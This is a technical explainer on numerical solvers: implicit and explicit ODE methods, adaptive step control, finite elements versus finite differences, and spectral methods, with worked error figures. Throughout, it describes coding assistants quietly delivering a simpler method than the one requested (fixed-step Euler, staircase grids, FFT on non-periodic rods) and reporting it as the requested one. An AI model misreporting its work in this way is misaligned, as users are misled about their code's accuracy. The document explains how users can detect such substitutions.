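Newton's method avoids the limit because it uses the slope of the equation it is solving. On y′ = −Ly, it finds the exact implicit step in one pass for any value of hL. A nonlinear equation takes more passes. For y′ = −y² with y = 1 and a step of h = 100, the implicit value z satisfies z + 100z² = 1. Starting from 1, fixed-point iteration gives −99 and then −980,099. Newton's method gives 0.502, 0.259, 0.146 and 0.104, and reaches the answer, 0.0951, by the sixth pass. Newton's method can still fail on harder equations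 if the first guess is poor. A shorter step usually helps because the old value is then a better guess, but the step does not have to satisfy hL < 1.

In production solvers, the choice of iteration is part of the method. According to SUNDIALS's *Mathematical Considerations*, CVODE by default uses Newton iteration with a matrix built from the Jacobian, and offers fixed-point iteration for problems that aren't stiff. SUNDIALS has since added an option that estimates stiffness and switches between the two, for users who are unsure which they need.

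Someone reading the delivered code for a stiff problem should look for the Jacobian or an approximation to it. For a complete implicit step, *ChemGen* (2025), a program that generates code for simulating reacting gases, writes out the derivative of every reaction rate with respect to every variable and adds 1/h on the diagonal to form the Newton matrix. An assistant that skips this work can still produce a function that looks implicit, with a loop, a tolerance and the new time in the right place.

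Code that follows a BDF formula may still be explicit. *Semi-Discrete in Time Method for Time-Dependent Equations by Random Neural Basis* includes versions of the BDF formulas labelled as explicit, which were slightly less accurate than the implicit ones.

### When an implicit method does worse

A user who asks for an implicit integrator may be wrong to want one. In *Implicit ODE Solvers Are Not Universally More Robust than Explicit ODE Solvers* (2025), Rackauckas, who develops solvers for the Julia language, argues against the common advice to switch to an implicit method whenever an explicit one has trouble. He grants that the advice often works. His first example is an object cooling towards 300 degrees. At default tolerances, an explicit Runge–Kutta solver produced false oscillations in the temperature curve, while a BDF solver did not. Tightening the tolerances removed the oscillations.

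His objection starts from the same amplification factors. For a growing solution, y′ = ry with r positive, implicit Euler's factor is 1/(1 − hr). If hr = 3, this is −0.5, so the computed solution changes sign and halves in size at every step, while the exact solution grows about twentyfold. Explicit Euler's factor is 4, which is much too small but still gives growth. Implicit Euler makes a growing solution decay whenever hr is greater than 2.

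One reply to this point, which Rackauckas mentions, is that a model whose solution grows forever is probably wrong, and numerical errors grow along with the solution anyway. But many realistic models grow for a short time. For example, if the Van der Pol oscillator with μ = 1000 starts just off x = 0, the velocity at first grows at a rate of nearly 1000 and the mass moves away almost immediately. Implicit Euler with a fixed step of 0.003 damps this motion instead. An adaptive solver would normally detect the large error and shorten the step, but a simple hand-written loop would not.

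Oscillations cause trouble even for a good library solver. Rackauckas takes a point that moves around a circle 80 times in one time unit, according to u₁′ = 500u₂ and u₂′ = −500u₁. The explicit solver Tsit5, a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method with adaptive steps, kept the point close to the circle, though its energy slowly grew. CVODE's BDF method did not reproduce the circle at all. Some engineering tools that use implicit solvers by default moved the point to the centre, which Rackauckas compares to the Earth soon hitting the Sun.

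His comparison supports Tsit5 but not explicit Euler. On this problem, each explicit Euler step multiplies the radius by √(1 + (500h)²), and each implicit Euler step divides it by the same factor. With h = 0.0001, or about 126 steps per revolution, the radius after one time unit is about 260,000 times too large with explicit Euler and 260,000 times too small with implicit Euler. Keeping the radius within 1 percent would take either method about 12.5 million steps. An assistant that replaced BDF with Tsit5 here would improve the result, but one that replaced it with explicit Euler would still produce a useless answer.

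Not all implicit methods cause this damping, either. On a pure oscillation, the trapezoidal rule's factor has size exactly 1, so the radius doesn't change. Rackauckas recommends the rule for somewhat stiff problems with oscillations worth keeping, such as some electrical circuits, but warns that it is often not stable enough for very stiff problems. The implicit midpoint rule has the same factor on linear problems. Burkardt and Trenchea, in *Refactorization of the Midpoint Rule*, show that one extra line turns an implicit Euler program into a midpoint one. The program takes an implicit Euler step of half the length, doubles the result and subtracts the old value.

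An assistant that spots an unsuitable request can therefore help the user by explaining the problem. For the rotating point, it could write, "BDF will damp this oscillation, so I suggest an adaptive Runge–Kutta method or the implicit midpoint rule." If it switches to an explicit solver without telling the user, and the user later adds friction with a decay rate of 100,000, the solver will need steps of a few hundred-thousandths or less, and the user will still believe the code uses BDF.

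## Fixed steps and low order where adaptive or high-order integration was requested

Tsit5 followed the rotating point well because it is fifth-order accurate and chooses its own steps. If an assistant drops either property in code for a non-stiff problem, the code remains stable at any sensible step size. The user therefore sees a smooth, plausible curve, but its error may be far larger than the requested method's.

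### What a lower order costs

The cooling cup, y′ = −y with y(0) = 1, shows how much accuracy is lost. The exact value at t = 1 is 0.367879. Each RK4 step of size h multiplies y by 1 − h + h²/2 − h³/6 + h⁴/24, which matches the series for e^(−h) through the fourth power of h, while each explicit Euler step multiplies y by 1 − h, which matches only through the first power.

| | Explicit Euler | RK4 |
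|---|---|---|
| Error at t = 1 with h = 0.1 | 0.0192 | 0.00000033 |
| Error with h = 0.05 | 0.0094 | 0.000000020 |
| Error with h = 0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.000000000031 |
| Steps needed for an error of 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 million | 24 |
| Slope evaluations for that error | 18.4 million | 96 |

Suppose y' = −y, with y(0) = 1, is integrated to t = 1 in ten steps of h = 0.1. Euler's result is wrong by 5 percent. RK4 does four times as much work per step, but even when Euler takes 40 steps to match that work, its error is 0.0046, about 14,000 times the error of RK4 with ten steps.

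The gap between Euler and RK4 depends on how much accuracy the user wants. For an error of 1 percent, Euler needs about 50 steps and RK4 needs two, and neither run takes noticeable time. For an error of 10⁻⁸, Euler needs 18 million steps, which a compiled program can still run quickly for a single equation but which are impractical for a model with a million unknowns.

Rounding can also prevent Euler's method from reaching that accuracy. In single-precision arithmetic, which is common in code for graphics processors, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Euler's method needs a step of 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ for an error of 10⁻⁸. Once y has fallen to about 0.55, each step subtracts less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers, so the result rounds back to the old value and the cup's computed temperature stops falling.

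A user can measure the order of the delivered code. If the error is close to Ch^p, where C depends on the problem but not on the step, then two runs with steps h₁ and h₂ and errors E₁ and E₂ give the observed order

p = log(E₁/E₂) / log(h₁/h₂).

For Euler with h = 0.1 and h = 0.05, the observed order is log(0.01920/0.00939) / log 2 = 1.03. For RK4 with the same steps, it is 4.06. If a program is described as fourth-order but its observed order is 1.03 on a smooth problem, it contains either a different method or a bug.

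The formula uses errors measured against a reference solution. If none is available, the user can run the program with steps h, h/2 and h/4 and use the differences between successive results instead. Euler gives 0.34868, 0.35849 and 0.36323 for steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The differences are 0.00981 and 0.00475, so the observed order is 1.05. The estimate becomes unreliable when the steps are so short that rounding error dominates. For RK4 on the cooling cup, this happens near h = 0.001, where the method's own error would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

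Error figures can also change what a model writes. *PDE-SHARP* (Fazliani and Udell, 2025) found that models free to choose a scheme switched from a first-order to a second-order one for an advection equation after they received error figures for their programs.

### How a high-order program loses its order

A program with a correct RK4 routine can still be less than fourth-order accurate, because the least accurate part of the calculation limits the overall order.

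A BDF method needs several starting values, and explicit Euler is the easiest way to supply them, but this can lower the order of the whole run. If the first step of an RK4 run on the cooling cup is an Euler step, the error at t = 1 with h = 0.1 rises from 0.00000033 to 0.0020. With h = 0.05 the error is 0.00048, so the observed order is 2.05, even though every other step uses RK4. A fourth-order BDF code that starts with Euler steps drops to second order for the same reason. Second-order BDF keeps its order after an Euler start, because the error from the single Euler step is proportional to h², as is the method's own global error.

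Input data can also impose a lower limit. *KELP v1.0* (Kuznetsov, Androsov and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that tracks particles drifting in ocean currents and is designed for coding agents to operate. Ocean models store velocities at intervals, for example once an hour, so the program has to fill in the values in between. The simplest way is to draw a straight line from one stored value to the next.

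An eight-hour test of the effect used a current with a known particle path, the sum of a steady eastward flow and a slowly rotating velocity of 0.26 metres per second. When the velocity was linearly interpolated between hourly snapshots, RK4 and a second-order Runge–Kutta method (RK2) both missed the true final position by 55.8 metres at every step size.

The two figures agree because both methods integrate a straight line exactly, and the velocity is interpolated along straight lines between hourly values. Each line cuts across the true curve, which makes the rotating velocity about 1.1 percent too weak on average. This velocity should carry the particle about 5.2 kilometres, so the error is about 56 metres. Neither a shorter step nor a higher order could reduce it. A user who halves the step and sees no change might conclude that the answer has converged.

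Replacing the straight lines with piecewise cubic curves lowered the limit to about 3.7 metres. RK4 reached it with one-hour steps, while RK2 needed shorter ones. Shortening the interval between snapshots also reduced the error, roughly in proportion to the square of the interval for straight lines and to its fourth power for cubic curves.

Kuznetsov and colleagues wrote this result into the task instructions that agents read before preparing a run. The agent uses RK2 with linear interpolation by default, and it pairs RK4 with cubic interpolation. Without such an instruction, an assistant could switch the integrator to RK4, leave the interpolation unchanged, and report a fourth-order calculation. That would satisfy a request for RK4 but not a request for fourth-order accuracy.

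The practical loss from using a lower-order method can be small. In a global ocean model with daily velocities, switching from RK4 with cubic interpolation to RK2 with linear interpolation shifted the particles by a median of 0.23 kilometres after 30 days. Transferring the velocities to the finest of three alternative grids shifted the particles by 0.4 kilometres.

The same limit applies to interpolation in space. *Computing cost-effective particle trajectories in numerically calculated incompressible fluids using geometric methods* (2019) recommends a step size that makes the integration error about as large as the interpolation error. A much shorter step requires more computation, but the path it converges to still contains the interpolation error.

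A jump in the equations can also make a high-order method lose its order of accuracy. Suppose a heater warms an object by 1 degree per minute and switches off after 0.53 minutes. With a step of 0.1 minutes, the RK4 step from 0.5 to 0.6 uses a slope of 1 at the start, 0 twice in the middle and 0 at the end, so it adds 0.0167 degrees instead of the correct 0.03. With a step of 0.05, the step that contains the switch uses slopes of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and adds 0.0417 degrees. The error changes from −0.0133 to +0.0117, although halving the step of a fourth-order method should cut the error to a sixteenth.

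The remedy is to end one step exactly at the switch and begin the next one there. An assistant can do this easily if the switching time is in the request. If the switch depends on the solution, as with a thermostat, the program has to find the switching time during the run.

### How adaptive step control works

An adaptive solver must estimate its error at every step, usually without an exact solution to compare with. It can compute the step with two formulas of different order and treat the difference between the results as the error of the less accurate one. Running two separate methods roughly doubles the work, so solvers normally use an embedded pair, in which both formulas share most of their slopes.

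Mirzaei builds the simplest such pair from explicit Euler and the midpoint version of RK2. The program computes the slope k₁ at the start, follows it for half a step, and computes the slope k₂ there. Euler's result is y + hk₁ and the midpoint result is y + hk₂, so the estimated error is the size of h(k₂ − k₁). On the cooling cup with y = 1, a first step of h = 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.001, the procedure is as follows:

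1. The program estimates the error. The slopes are −1 and −0.9, so Euler gives 0.80 and the midpoint formula gives 0.82. The difference is 0.02, close to Euler's true error of 0.0187.
2. It accepts or rejects the step. Since 0.02 is larger than 0.001, it discards both results and stays at the old time.
3. It computes a new step size from h_new = 0.9 h (tol/err)^(1/(q+1)), where tol is the tolerance, err is the estimated error and q is the lower of the two orders. Here q = 1, and the new step is 0.9 × 0.2 × √0.05 = 0.040.
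4. It tries again. The estimate is now 0.00081, so the program accepts the step and keeps the midpoint value of 0.96056, which is wrong by about 0.00001. The formula from stage 3 then gives the next step size.

The exponent follows from the local error of the lower-order formula, which is proportional to h^(q+1). Multiplying the step by s multiplies this error by s^(q+1), and setting the new error equal to the tolerance and solving for s gives the formula. The factor 0.9 is a safety margin, because the error estimate is approximate, and Mirzaei uses 0.8 instead.

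As the cup cools, the slope changes less and the adaptive solver takes longer steps. When the temperature gap has fallen to 0.01, the steps are about 0.40, ten times their initial length. A fixed-step program with the same initial accuracy would still take steps of 0.04.

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, applies the same procedure in its default ODE solver, RK45. The solver uses a pair of formulas by Dormand and Prince, estimating the error of the fourth-order formula but continuing from the fifth-order value. In SciPy 1.1.0's *rk.py*, the exponent is 1/5 and the safety factor is 0.9, so if the error estimate is 32 times the tolerance, the solver retries with 0.45 times the step. A single adjustment never cuts the step to less than a fifth of its size or lengthens it more than tenfold.

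Readers can check whether delivered code is adaptive by looking for an error estimate, a comparison with the tolerance, and a branch that discards failed steps. A loop that sets h = 0.01/|slope| varies its step size but never estimates an error, so it is a substitution if the user asked for adaptive error control.

Some programs have all the parts of an adaptive solver but shorten their steps when the error is too large without ever lengthening them beyond a fixed limit. Mirzaei's 25-line teaching example resets the step size to tol^(1/3) after every accepted step, so with a tolerance of 0.001 its steps never exceed 0.1. It controls the error, but it can't save work by taking longer steps where the solution is nearly flat.

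### What a tolerance controls

SciPy's solver keeps the estimated error of each step below atol + rtol × |y|. The relative tolerance, rtol, sets the number of correct digits and defaults to 0.001. The absolute tolerance, atol, sets the number of correct decimal places and defaults to 0.000001.

These defaults can be too loose for both large and small values. For a temperature of 300 kelvin, they allow an error of 0.3 kelvin in a single step. For very small quantities, the absolute tolerance of 0.000001 dominates. Robertson's chemical reaction, a standard stiff problem, has an intermediate substance whose concentration never exceeds about 0.000037, and an error of 0.000001 is nearly 3 percent of that peak. SciPy lets the user set a separate absolute tolerance for each variable, and a request involving trace substances should mention the smallest amount that matters.

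An adaptive solver applies its tolerance to the estimated error of each step, so a tolerance of 0.001 does not guarantee a final error below 0.001. An example in SciPy's documentation shows this on a very easy problem. With the default tolerances, the solver integrates y′ = −0.5y from y = 2 at t = 0 to t = 10 and returns 0.013508. The exact value is 0.013476, so the relative error is 0.24 percent, more than twice the relative tolerance. Each of the seven steps passed the error test, but their errors accumulated.

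The discrepancy can be much larger if nearby solutions move apart. For y′ = 5(y − cos t) − sin t with y(0) = 1, the exact solution is again cos t, but any error grows like e^(5t). An error of 10⁻⁶ in an early step becomes about 485 by t = 4, even if the solver makes no further errors. Mirzaei notes that controlling the local error is good enough in practice if the user sets a smaller tolerance than seems necessary. Rerunning the program with a tolerance a hundred times smaller shows roughly how many digits to trust, and would reveal the problem with this equation immediately.

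The times at which a program stores its results need not match the steps its solver takes. In SciPy, the user lists the output times in an argument called t_eval, while the solver continues to choose its own steps. On the decay example, its steps ranged from 0.11 to 1.80, and with t_eval set to 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10, it returned values at exactly those times. Evenly spaced results therefore don't show that the solver used fixed steps. Using the output interval as the step size is a more serious mistake. An assistant asked to save the result every 0.1 seconds might write a loop that also steps by 0.1 seconds, and the user would lose the error control without seeing any difference in the output file.

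An adaptive solver can also step over a short event without evaluating the equations while it lasts. SciPy's documentation includes an example of a cannonball under constant gravity. The two formulas that the solver compares to estimate its error both solve this problem exactly, apart from rounding, so each step is ten times longer than the last, growing from 0.0001 to 10 in six steps. The next step runs from t = 11.1 to t = 100, where the requested interval ends, and the solver's first new evaluation in that step is at about t = 29. If a gust of wind acted on the ball between t = 20 and t = 21, the solver would miss it and report no error. Setting a small enough maximum step size, which SciPy leaves unlimited by default, prevents this, so the user should state how long the shortest disturbance lasts.

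### An orbit with a close approach

A planet on a very elongated orbit shows why users ask for adaptive steps. Suppose the orbit has an eccentricity of 0.9, with units chosen so that the average of the planet's smallest and largest distances from the star is 1 and one orbit takes 2π. The distance then varies between 0.1 and 1.9. At distance r, the motion changes noticeably over a time of about r^(3/2), which is how long a planet on a circular orbit of that radius takes to turn through one radian. This time scale is 2.62 at the far point and 0.032 at the near point, a ratio of about 83.

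Suppose the assistant delivers RK4 with a fixed step of 0.131, a twentieth of the time scale at the planet's farthest point from the star. The planet moves slowly there, and its path looks smooth. At closest approach, its speed is 4.36, so a straight-line step would cover a distance of 0.57, nearly six times its distance from the star. A single RK4 step from this point changes the planet's total energy from −0.5 to about +7.3. With positive energy, the simulated planet is no longer bound to the star and flies away. RK4's fourth-order accuracy doesn't prevent this error, because the step is about four times the time scale at closest approach.

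A fixed step of one-twentieth of the time scale at the near point avoids the failure but takes about 3,970 steps per orbit. Setting each step to one-twentieth of the local time scale would take only 167. The planet spends only about 7 percent of its time within a distance of 0.5, so most of the fixed steps are far shorter than necessary. A real adaptive solver chooses its steps from the tolerance, so its count would differ, but it would save steps for the same reason.

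For a single orbit, the user may not mind a program that takes 24 times as many steps. The greater risk is that the fixed step becomes too long when the user changes the problem. At an eccentricity of 0.99, the time scale at closest approach falls to 0.001, which is shorter than the step of 0.0016 that worked before. An adaptive solver would shorten its steps without any change to the code.

### When fixed steps are the right choice

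Users who ask for adaptive steps may sometimes be better off with fixed ones, for example when simulating planets over millions of orbits. Symplectic methods such as leapfrog, which alternately updates positions and velocities, keep the energy error within a narrow range instead of letting it drift. This works because the computed orbit very nearly conserves a slightly altered energy that depends on the step size. An ordinary step-size controller keeps changing that altered energy and usually loses the benefit. On an elongated orbit, fixed-step leapfrog still needs a step short enough for the closest approach, unless the user chooses a variant that can vary its steps without losing this benefit.

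Real-time control is a different reason to use a fixed step. If a drone's computer must predict the drone's motion every millisecond, each calculation must finish within that millisecond. A fixed RK4 step always needs four slope evaluations, but an adaptive solver may reject several attempted steps when the motion becomes difficult and deliver the prediction too late.

Fixed steps also make sense when the input data limit the accuracy, as in the ocean simulations with RK2, or when a result must be comparable with an earlier one. When Kuznetsov and colleagues repeated an earlier study of particles around offshore wind farms, both programs used explicit Euler with steps of 300 seconds so that the integrator would not cause differences between the results.

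None of these reasons justifies explicit Euler as a general replacement. Leapfrog is second-order accurate and, like Euler, needs only one new force calculation per step. The reasons also don't justify using Euler without saying so. *Drift Field Net* (2026), a paper on learning ocean drift from observations, computes its particle paths with explicit Euler and explains that it chose the method because it is simple and takes little computation. It also states that the method is only first-order accurate, so readers who need more accuracy know which part to replace.

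A user who wants fixed steps has to supply the information that the program would otherwise get from its error estimates. The request should name the method, the step size and the fastest motion the step must resolve, and say how the program should check that the step is short enough. For a real-time system it should also give the time limit, and for stored input data the interpolation method. A request for the elongated orbit could read: "Use leapfrog with 4,000 equal steps per orbit, and stop with a warning if the energy error exceeds 1 percent." If the user later raised the eccentricity to 0.99, the program would stop with that warning because the step would be too long.

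## Coarse finite differences where a finite-element or spectral method was requested

The orbit program needed only a time-stepping rule, but a PDE program also needs a method for discretizing space. An assistant asked for finite elements or a spectral method may deliver finite differences on a coarse rectangular grid. Sometimes this substitution does almost no harm, and deriving the equations the program would solve under the requested method helps show when.

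### From the Poisson equation to a matrix

Suppose a heater warms a thin metal plate whose edges stay at temperature 0. Once the temperature u has settled, it obeys the Poisson equation, −(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) = f, where f is the heating rate in suitable units. On a square grid with spacing Δx, replacing both second derivatives with differences gives the five-point formula:

(4u − u_left − u_right − u_above − u_below)/Δx² = f,

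where u is the temperature at a grid point and the other four are the temperatures at its neighbours.

A sum of tent functions can't go into the Poisson equation directly, because a tent has a kink at its peak and no second derivative there. The finite-element method gets round this by multiplying the equation by a test function v that is zero along the edges and integrating over the plate. Integration by parts then moves one derivative from u to v:

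∫ ∇u · ∇v = ∫ f v,

where ∇u is the gradient of u, the vector of its slopes in x and y. This is the weak form. It contains only first derivatives, and the method requires it to hold when v is any one of the tents, so there is one equation for each unknown temperature.

On a rod, the equation is −u″ = f. Suppose the cell to the left of node i has length a and the cell to the right has length b. The tent at node i rises with slope 1/a and falls with slope −1/b, and the weak form becomes

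−u(i−1)/a + (1/a + 1/b)u(i) − u(i+1)/b = ∫ f v.

*On explicit form of the FEM stiffness matrix* (2020) gives the same three coefficients. If f = 1, the right-hand side is the area under the tent, (a + b)/2. With the ends of a rod of length 1 at temperature 0 and nodes at 0.25 and 0.5, the equations are 8u₁ − 4u₂ = 0.25 and −4u₁ + 6u₂ = 0.375. Their solution is u₁ = 0.09375 and u₂ = 0.125, which matches the exact solution x(1 − x)/2 at both nodes, even though the last cell is twice as long as the others. (Exact values at the nodes are a peculiarity of this one-dimensional equation.)

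On a plate, the cells are triangles. Each tent has a constant gradient on each triangle, so the integral on the left of the weak form is the dot product of two gradients times the triangle's area. For a right-angled triangle with two equal sides, the right-angled corner paired with itself gives 1, and each of the other corners paired with itself gives ½. The right-angled corner paired with either of the others gives −½, and the other two paired with each other give 0. These values follow from the formula for isosceles triangles in *Unique continuation principles for finite-element discretizations of the Laplacian* (2024). They don't depend on the triangle's size, because halving the sides doubles the gradients and quarters the area.

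The program then adds each triangle's nine numbers to a large matrix, in the rows and columns that belong to the triangle's three corners. This step is called assembly, and it produces the stiffness matrix. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025), a set of coding tasks for language models, describes the same sequence from weak form to assembly.

Finite-element code has a list of triangles with their corners and a loop that adds small matrices to a large one, or it calls a library that handles both. A loop over i and j that reads u[i+1, j] and u[i−1, j] implements finite differences, whatever the function is called.

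### Where the two methods give the same matrix

Suppose the plate is square and the mesh divides it into equal squares, each cut in two along the same diagonal. Every interior node is the right-angled corner of two triangles and a 45° corner of four others. Each right-angled corner contributes 1 to the node's diagonal entry and each 45° corner contributes ½, so the entry is 2 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 4. The edge to each horizontal or vertical neighbour is a short side of two triangles and contributes 2 × (−½) = −1. The edge to a diagonal neighbour is a long side and contributes 0.

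These are the coefficients 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1 of the five-point formula. Xu and Zikatanov (2016) also note in *Algebraic Multigrid Methods* that the stiffness matrix on this mesh is exactly the finite-difference one. The right-hand sides agree too if f is constant, since the volume under each tent is Δx². If f varies, finite elements use a weighted average of f around the node, while finite differences use its value at the node. The resulting difference is small on a fine grid.

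The accuracy is therefore about the same. The five-point formula is second-order accurate for smooth solutions, according to *A Quantum Path to Partial Differential Equations* (2026). Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen (2026), in *PDE-Agents*, tested linear elements on two heat problems on a square and measured orders of accuracy of 2.04 and 2.00. A user who asked for linear elements on this plate and received the five-point formula has lost little except the ability to change the problem.

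A change of material is enough to make the two methods give different results. When the conductivity α varies along a rod, the equation becomes −(αu′)′ = f. For example, a rod might have α = 1 in the left half and α = 0.01 in the right half, no heating, and its left and right ends held at 0 and 1. Nearly all of the temperature difference then falls across the right half, and the temperature at the joint is 0.0099. Finite elements with a node at the joint reproduce this exactly, because each cell's term in the sum uses that cell's own conductivity.

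Suppose the program uses α(i)(−u(i+1) + 2u(i) − u(i−1))/Δx² = f(i), which is correct when α is the same everywhere. With f = 0, α drops out of the equation, and the program returns a straight line with 0.5 at the joint, however fine the grid is. Finite differences can give the right answer here, but the programmer has to know to rewrite the formula using the conductivity between each pair of grid points.

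If the plate conducts heat less well vertically than horizontally, by a constant factor ε, the five-point formula still matches the finite-element matrix on the uniform mesh, with −ε in place of −1 for the vertical neighbours. If the direction of poor conduction runs diagonally, as it might in a sheet of wood cut at an angle, the finite-element matrix also has a nonzero entry for the neighbour along the long side of the triangle, which the five-point formula leaves out.

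### Curved walls

A round hole in the plate causes more trouble. A mesh generator can place the corners of triangles on the circle and replace the arc with short straight lines. For a hole of radius 0.15, the size Adhikari and colleagues use in one of their examples, a line of length 0.02 departs from the arc by at most 0.0003. A simple finite-difference program marks each grid cell as inside or outside the hole, often with a test such as x² + y² < r², so the edge becomes a staircase. With cells of width 0.02, the edge can be misplaced by up to 0.014.

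A finer grid moves the staircase boundary closer to the circle, but its steps still run horizontally and vertically. Its total length therefore stays near 8r, about 27 percent more than the circumference of 2πr. Suppose a uniformly heated disc loses heat through its rim at a rate proportional to the rim's temperature above the surroundings. In the steady state, all the heat the disc receives leaves through the rim. If the program counts the staircase's full length, the computed temperature difference between the rim and the surroundings is about 21 percent too small at every grid spacing.

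Waves show a subtler pattern. Häggblad and Runborg (2014), in *Accuracy of staircase approximations in finite-difference methods for wave propagation*, analysed the Yee scheme, a popular second-order method for sound and electromagnetic waves, at a slanted wall. They found errors of three sizes:

- Waves in open space have the usual second-order error.
- The reflected wave has a first-order error, because the staircase reflects it with a slightly wrong phase.
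- Next to the wall, the error in the velocity doesn't shrink at all as the grid becomes finer, though it dies away exponentially over the neighbouring grid points.

The root-mean-square velocity error over the whole region falls only as the square root of Δx, so a grid a hundred times finer cuts it by a factor of ten. Häggblad and Runborg conclude that the scheme works as well as it does in practice because the worst errors stay at the wall. It may be accurate enough for finding the sound level in the middle of a room, but not for finding the speed of the air along the wall. The persistent error disappears if the wall is parallel to the grid or at exactly 45 degrees to it, which are also the easiest orientations to choose for a test.

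Staircase boundaries can cause errors in more elaborate methods too. *High-order polynomial corrections for embedded curved boundaries in discontinuous Galerkin methods* (2026) points out that the angle between a staircase face and the true wall stays the same size on every mesh. In its channel test, the artificial energy produced at the wall grew like 1/Δx, so refining the mesh increased it.

Finite differences can avoid the staircase if the grid bends with the wall or the scheme treats the wall separately. *Local Compatibility Boundary Conditions for High-Order Accurate Finite-Difference Approximations of PDEs* (2021) simulates a pulse travelling down a channel shaped like a quarter of a ring, using a formula that maps the ring to a rectangle. Its second-, fourth- and sixth-order schemes all keep their order of accuracy. *Difference Approximations of the Neumann Problem for the Second Order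 Wave Equation* (Kreiss, Petersson and Yström, 2004) keeps a square grid and uses special formulas where the wall cuts through it, with second- or third-order accuracy at the wall. These methods take far more work to implement than a test for whether a cell is inside the wall, so a user can usually tell from the code which kind they have.

Triangles don't guarantee high accuracy either. *A hybrid numerical method for elastic wave propagation in discontinuous media* (2024) used a relative of the finite-element method with straight-sided triangles along a curved surface. The fourth- and sixth-order versions kept their order when they computed the force on the straight segments, but lost two orders when they used the exact direction of the curved surface instead. The suggested remedy is triangles with curved sides, so a request for high-order elements on a curved shape should also specify the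 shape of the sides.

### Flux conditions and local refinement

Many problems fix the heat flow through an edge instead of its temperature. The weak form includes this flow automatically, because integration by parts leaves an extra term for any edge where v isn't zero. That term is zero if the edge is insulated, so the program only needs to add an integral along each edge with a known, nonzero flow.

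A finite-difference program needs a separate formula at the edge. For example, a rod with −u″ = 1, u = 0 at the left end and insulation at the right has an exact temperature of 0.5 at the right end. The obvious formula sets the last two grid values equal so that the slope between them is zero, which gives 0.45 with Δx = 0.1 and 0.475 with Δx = 0.05. The interior formula is second-order accurate, but this edge formula makes the whole calculation first-order. Linear elements give exactly 0.5, and so do finite differences if the program adds an imaginary point beyond the end and gives it the same value as the last point before the end.

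Users also ask for finite elements because triangles can be small in one place and large in another. Suppose a laser heats a spot on a square plate of side 1, and resolving the temperature requires a spacing of 0.001 within a square of side 0.1 around the spot but only 0.05 elsewhere. A uniform grid at the finer spacing has about a million points. A mesh refined around the spot needs roughly 11,000, plus some for the transition. An assistant that delivers a uniform grid has to either accept a slow program or use a spacing too coarse to resolve the spot, and on a laptop it will probably use the coarse spacing.

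### Why spectral methods converge so fast

A Fourier spectral method writes a solution that repeats every 2π as a sum of sines and cosines. The amplitude of the wave that repeats k times is an integral of the solution multiplied by that wave. Each integration by parts differentiates the solution and introduces a factor of 1/k, and the boundary terms cancel because the solution repeats. After m integrations by parts, the amplitude is at most a constant times 1/k^m, so stopping the sum at k = K leaves an error of at most a constant times K^(1−m).

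If the solution has derivatives of every order, m can be arbitrarily large, so the spectral error falls faster than any fixed power of the grid spacing. The error of second-order finite differences still falls only like Δx² for such a solution.

The function u = 3/(5 − 4 cos x), a smooth bump of height 3, makes the comparison easy because each cosine in its Fourier series has half the amplitude of the one before. The table gives the largest error of the best piecewise-linear approximation on equally spaced points and of the Fourier sum with the same number of unknowns.

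| Unknowns | Straight lines between grid values | Fourier sum |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.098 | 0.0020 |
| 41 | 0.032 | 0.0000019 |
| 81 | 0.0088 | 0.0000000000018 |

Going from 41 unknowns to 81 cuts the straight-line error to about a quarter and the Fourier error to about a millionth. The straight lines would need more than 5,000 unknowns to match the accuracy of the Fourier sum with 41.

If the solution has a jump, such as a shock wave in a gas, the argument fails at the first integration by parts, which leaves a term that doesn't cancel. The amplitudes then fall only like 1/k. Close to the jump, the sum overshoots by about 9 percent of the jump's height, and adding more terms makes the overshoot narrower but not lower. For this reason, *Spectral Methods in MATLAB* (Trefethen, 2000) demonstrates the method's accuracy on functions of varying smoothness.

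A Fourier sum can also introduce a jump that the user doesn't see in the problem. If a rod has one end at 0 and the other at 1, the sum treats the two ends as neighbours and has to represent a sudden drop from 1 to 0. If a user asks for a spectral method on this rod and the assistant uses a fast Fourier transform, the code is nominally spectral but lacks the accuracy expected of a spectral method. Chebyshev polynomials don't require the solution to repeat and are the usual choice here.

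Nonlinear equations add the hazard of aliasing, in which a wave too short for the grid appears as a longer one. On 16 equally spaced points around a circle, cos 12x and cos 4x have identical values. If the solution contains cos 6x and the equation squares it, the resulting cos 12x term appears as cos 4x. These errors can build up from step to step until the run blows up. The standard precaution is to discard the shortest third of the waves before multiplying. On this grid, that leaves waves up to k = 5, whose products reach k = 10 and appear as k = 6, which the program then discards.

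### A loud failure: explicit steps for the heat equation

Some replacements, like the staircase, return a plausible picture with the wrong numbers, so the failure is easy to miss. Others return values that nobody could mistake for an answer. The standard example is explicit time-stepping of the heat equation.

With diffusivity 1, the explicit finite-difference rule for a rod is

u_new(i) = u(i) + r(u(i+1) − 2u(i) + u(i−1)), where r = Δt/Δx²

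and Δt is the time step. The most dangerous error alternates in sign from one grid point to the next. If it is +e at one point and −e at both neighbours, the bracket equals −4e, so the amplification factor is 1 − 4r. The rule is stable only if r is at most ½, or Δt ≤ Δx²/2.

With Δt = 0.001 and Δx = 0.05, r is 0.4 and the factor is −0.6, so the alternating error dies out. If a user then halves only the spacing to check the result, r becomes 1.6 and the factor becomes −5.4. A rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶ then grows 5.4-fold at every step, reaching order 1 after about 22 steps, at t = 0.022, and about 10¹⁶ after another 22.

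Other spatial methods have stricter limits. In *A Quantum Path to Partial Differential Equations*, the eigenvalues for the five-point formula reach almost 8/Δx², which halves the limit. Linear elements on a rod have a still stricter limit. When the temperature changes with time, neighbouring tents also overlap in the time-derivative term. This overlap produces a second matrix, the mass matrix, with entries Δx/6, 2Δx/3 and Δx/6 in each row. For the alternating error, these entries combine to only Δx/3, so the error changes three times as fast.

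| Spatial method, with explicit Euler in time | Longest stable step | At Δx = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences on a rod | Δx²/2 | 0.00125 |
| Finite differences on a plate | Δx²/4 | 0.00063 |
| Fourier spectral method on a rod | 2Δx²/π² | 0.00051 |
| Linear elements on a rod | Δx²/6 | 0.00042 |

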